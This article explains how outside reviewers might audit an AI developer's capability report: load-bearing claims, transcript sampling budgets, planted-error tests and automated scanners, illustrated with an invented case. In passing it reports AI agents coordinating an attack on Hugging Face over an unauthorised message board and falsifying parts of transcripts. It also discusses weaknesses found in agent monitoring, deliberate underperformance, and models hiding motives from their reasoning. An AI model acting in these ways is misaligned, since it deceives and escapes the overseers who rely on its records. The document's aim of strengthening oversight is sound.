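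Cotra doubts that auditing is the right model yet. A financial auditor can compare a company's sales figure with its invoices, but AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, came closer to this in a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, where they found weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected the working system, but METR has not verified this.

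## Planning a review of AI capability evidence

This section uses an invented case. An AI developer has used AI to help write a 300-page report, which concludes that the developer's new model can't break into a company's network without expert help. The developer also hands over 10,000 transcripts of its tests. Two outside reviewers have 80 hours each to decide whether the conclusion holds.

A real investigation had similar limits. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, about 144 person-hours at eight hours a day. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR has used several of the steps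 below, but no organisation seems to have published a review that combines them all.

### Step 1: Find what the conclusion depends on

The reviewers start with the conclusion and work back to its load-bearing claims, the ones whose failure would overturn it. In the invented report there are four:

- The model failed all 40 attempts to break into a simulated company network.
- It failed because it lacked the skill, and not because of broken tools, refusals or a short time limit.
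- It did not underperform on purpose.
- The developer tested the same model, with the same tools, that it plans to release.

By the auditors' sample-size formula, 40 failures in 40 attempts rule out only success rates above about 7%. A model that succeeds 3% of the time has a 30% chance of failing all 40 attempts, but a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100.

In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) suggest mapping each claim to its assumptions, sources and tests, and recording who has checked what. Under their proposal, an accountable person must resolve or explicitly accept the unchecked items before anyone acts on the work. They also warn that claims that support each other in a circle are not independent evidence, and a fluent AI-written report could easily hide such a circle. They have not tested this proposal.

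Before they open the report, the reviewers should also list the evidence they expect it to contain, because gaps are hard to notice without such a list. The list might include the original test plan, the number of runs the developer started, the runs it discarded, and results from a version of the model trained not to refuse requests.

People sometimes notice omissions. Aurigemma and Panko describe a 2004 experiment in which people found a variable missing from a spreadsheet formula 58% of the time, compared with an average of 37% for all the seeded errors. Software tools found the missing variable 18% of the time. People may have done well because they knew what the formula should contain. The junior journal reviewers who compared papers with a trial register had a similar advantage.

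For its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR sent the company a checklist of assumptions that its assessment depended on. One was that Anthropic knew of no unusual reason why its test results might be misleading. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, which matters because such pressure can teach a model to leave its real motives out of that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published its review.

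The transcripts may be incomplete or wrong. After the Hugging Face investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them a fuller set, but METR says the final set still lacked a small part of the relevant activity. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated.

These two cases are direct evidence that questioning a developer can uncover errors and gaps. The argument for listing the expected evidence in advance is based on an analogy with medical journals.

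### Step 2: Price the sample

At 20 minutes each, reading all 10,000 transcripts would take more than 3,300 hours, so the reviewers have to sample. A transcript is faulty if its result is misleading, for example because a tool broke and the developer recorded the failure as a lack of skill. The table shows how long a random sample would take to read and the highest fault rate that could remain if the reviewers found no faults, accepting the usual 5% risk of error.

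| Transcripts read | Hours | Highest remaining fault rate, if reviewers notice every fault | The same, if they notice half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 299 | 100 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 480 | 160 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 598 | 199 | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Reviewers who notice only half of the faults can't rule out a 1% fault rate, even if they spend all 160 hours on transcripts. The estimate of 20 minutes per transcript could also be too low. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) gives a rough estimate of six to eight minutes for a person to score a five-minute conversation with a voice assistant, and an AI agent may work for hours.

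The reviewers could save time by reading only parts of some transcripts. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, suggest reading the start and end, or a few turns on either side of an important moment. They also suggest picking transcripts that look unusual, such as runs that hit a limit or succeeded suspiciously fast. This should find more faults per hour, but the formula doesn't apply to these transcripts, so the reviewers need to keep them separate from the random sample.

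The two reviewers should read all 40 transcripts of the network test. A random sample of 299 from the full set would include about one of them on average and would have a 30% chance of including none, in which case the reviewers could spend 100 hours and learn nothing about the test that the conclusion depends on. One person can read all 40 in about 13 hours, so it would take about 27 hours of combined time for both to read them separately.

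That leads to a budget like this:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Both reviewers read the report separately, at 25 pages an hour | 24 |
| Trace the claims and question the developer | 16 |
| Both read the 40 transcripts of the network test | 27 |
| Read 150 of the other transcripts, chosen at random | 50 |
| Check transcripts that software flags | 25 |
| Write the verdict | 18 |

The random sample is the easiest item to cut, because it provides little evidence about the conclusion and mainly shows whether the developer's records are generally reliable. Still, 150 transcripts is a lot by current standards. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them.

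The formula holds for any random sample in any field. The assumption that reviewers notice half of the faults is a guess based on reviews of code, spreadsheets and journal papers, since nobody seems to have measured the rate for transcripts.

### Step 3: Measure the reviewers

Before the review starts, a colleague plants 20 errors in the reviewers' copies of the report. This adds almost nothing to their reading time. She removes the planted errors from the reviewers' list of findings before it goes to the developer.

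Suppose the reviewers find 8 of the 20 planted errors, a detection rate of 40%, along with 12 real errors. If they find real errors at the same rate, the report contains about 12 / 0.4 = 30 real errors, about 18 of which they missed. With so few planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 19% to 64%, so they could have missed between about 7 and 51 real errors.

If the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones, and the reviewers find only 20% of the real ones, the report contains about 60 real errors and the reviewers have missed 48 of them. Aurigemma and Panko cite research suggesting that this problem is common in software. People tend to plant simple errors, and the method has worked well for predicting how many easy errors remain but failed for difficult ones.

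One remedy is to estimate each kind of error separately. Suppose the colleague plants ten slips, such as a wrong total, and ten flaws in reasoning, and the reviewers find seven of the slips and one of the flaws. If the 12 real errors they found are ten slips and two flaws, the report contains about 14 slips and 20 flaws. About 22 errors remain, 18 of them flaws in reasoning. A rate based on one find in ten is very uncertain, but the reviewers could see from it that they are mostly catching slips.

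The colleague could make the flaws more realistic by copying some from real reports, such as the survey in which Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no. She should also create some omissions by deleting sentences that the argument needs.

Comparing the two reviewers' lists of errors, as in capture-recapture, would give another estimate of how many errors remain, though with only two reviewers it is likely to be too low. Neither this comparison nor planting errors shows whether any of the remaining errors would overturn the conclusion. If the reviewers miss many of the errors planted in the claims the conclusion depends on, they should recheck those claims before reading more transcripts.

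This step is based on an analogy with other kinds of review. Researchers have planted errors to test journal reviewers, programmers and auditors, but there seems to be no published test of this kind on people who review AI companies' risk reports.

### Step 4: Decide what machines should read

Software can search all 10,000 transcripts for specific signs of trouble. Dubois and colleagues, who include staff from METR and from the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, read some of the transcripts from models that had done unexpectedly badly on hacking challenges. They found that the models had refused parts of the task, so the scores understated what the models could do. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many refusals because the models worded them in different ways. The researchers then had a language model sort each transcript into one of four categories,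 from no refusal to persistent refusal.

Before relying on such a scanner, people should label some transcripts without seeing its output, including some it did not flag. The 150 random transcripts could serve for this. But if 1% of transcripts are faulty, 150 will contain only one or two faulty ones, so the reviewers would need to add some with known faults to estimate the scanner's detection rate. Dubois and colleagues also recommend making the scanner quote the passage it flags, because scanners sometimes report things that aren't there. Language models can favour their own writing, so the reviewers shouldn't check the report with the model that helped to write it.

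If the reviewers have several scanners, they need to choose one without checking every transcript. Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, work out how many verified answers are enough to guarantee that the chosen AI reviewer is close to the best one available. Suppose two scanners disagree on 30 transcripts. The reviewers spend six hours checking 18 of these and find that scanner A was right on 13 and scanner B on 5. Even if B is right on the other 12, A has only four fewer correct answers than B. The guarantee covers only this set of transcripts, and both scanners could still be inaccurate.

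The chosen scanner will probably flag more transcripts than the reviewers can read. If 1% of the 10,000 transcripts are faulty, and the scanner catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the sound ones, it will flag 377, of which 80 are faulty. Reading all 377 would take 126 hours, but the reviewers have 19 hours left after choosing a scanner, which is enough to read 57.

Reviewers could use a ranking method to decide which 57 transcripts to read. In the two-step filter that Nie and colleagues built for mathematical proofs, the checking model judges each suspected error 16 times. An error's score is the share of those times that the model calls it real and serious, and a proof's score is the highest of its error scores. On research-level problems, the same AI model scored 0.90 at judging specific suspected errors and 0.68 at judging whole solutions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.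 The filter discards the proofs with the highest scores, but reviewers looking for faults would read the highest-scoring transcripts first.

The method has also worked on real research. Nie and colleagues used it with stronger models on 11 mathematics papers from OpenAI and found mistakes in all of them, which experts confirmed. Correcting the mistakes didn't change any paper's main conclusions. A ranking can therefore lead reviewers to real errors that don't change the conclusion, so they should probably prioritize flags that concern claims the conclusion depends on.

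*When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) proposes a way to divide the review of a single document between an AI model and people. The model first assesses every factor on a fixed list, such as a paper's novelty and soundness. People then assess only as many of those factors as they have time for, chosen to improve the final decision the most.

The reviewers should record their own views of the report and the 40 network transcripts before they see any machine findings. The scanner should not be given the report's conclusion, since Claude Code recognised fewer impossible tasks once it had read the published paper. The scanner has to process most of the other transcripts first, because nobody has time to read them. The Hugging Face investigators also had too much to read and had to delegate much of their analysis to what METR called "often-unreliable AI agents".

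The advice on checking scanners is based on the experience of people who analyse AI transcripts, not on controlled experiments. The advice to have people read first is based mainly on an analogy with breast screening, and the advice on ranking mainly on an analogy with mathematics.

### Writing the verdict

In their verdict, reviewers should state separately whether they agree with a report's conclusion and whether the report's evidence supports it, as METR did for Anthropic's February 2026 report. They should also state what they lacked the expertise to judge. For METR, this included how AI research compares with fields such as cybersecurity.

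Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that audits of AI companies state the assumptions behind their findings, and that a finding lapse when one of its assumptions stops being true. They also want each audit to state which of four levels of assurance it provides. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and only at the highest could they rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. The invented review would be near the bottom, because its reviewers depend on transcripts the developer supplied.

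Nobody seems to have tested whether readers draw better conclusions from verdicts like these. In the invented case, the reviewers might write:

> We read all 40 transcripts of the network test and found no broken tools or refusals that would explain the failures. But a success rate of up to 7% is still possible, so we consider the conclusion plausible but not established. We read a random sample of 150 other transcripts and found no faults, though up to 4% could be faulty if we notice only half of all faults. We read 57 of the 377 transcripts that software flagged. We found 12 errors in the report and estimate that 18 remain, possibly as many as 51. We did not check whether the model underperformed on purpose, or whether the developer tested the version it plans to release. This verdict no longer applies if the developer changes the model or gives it new tools.
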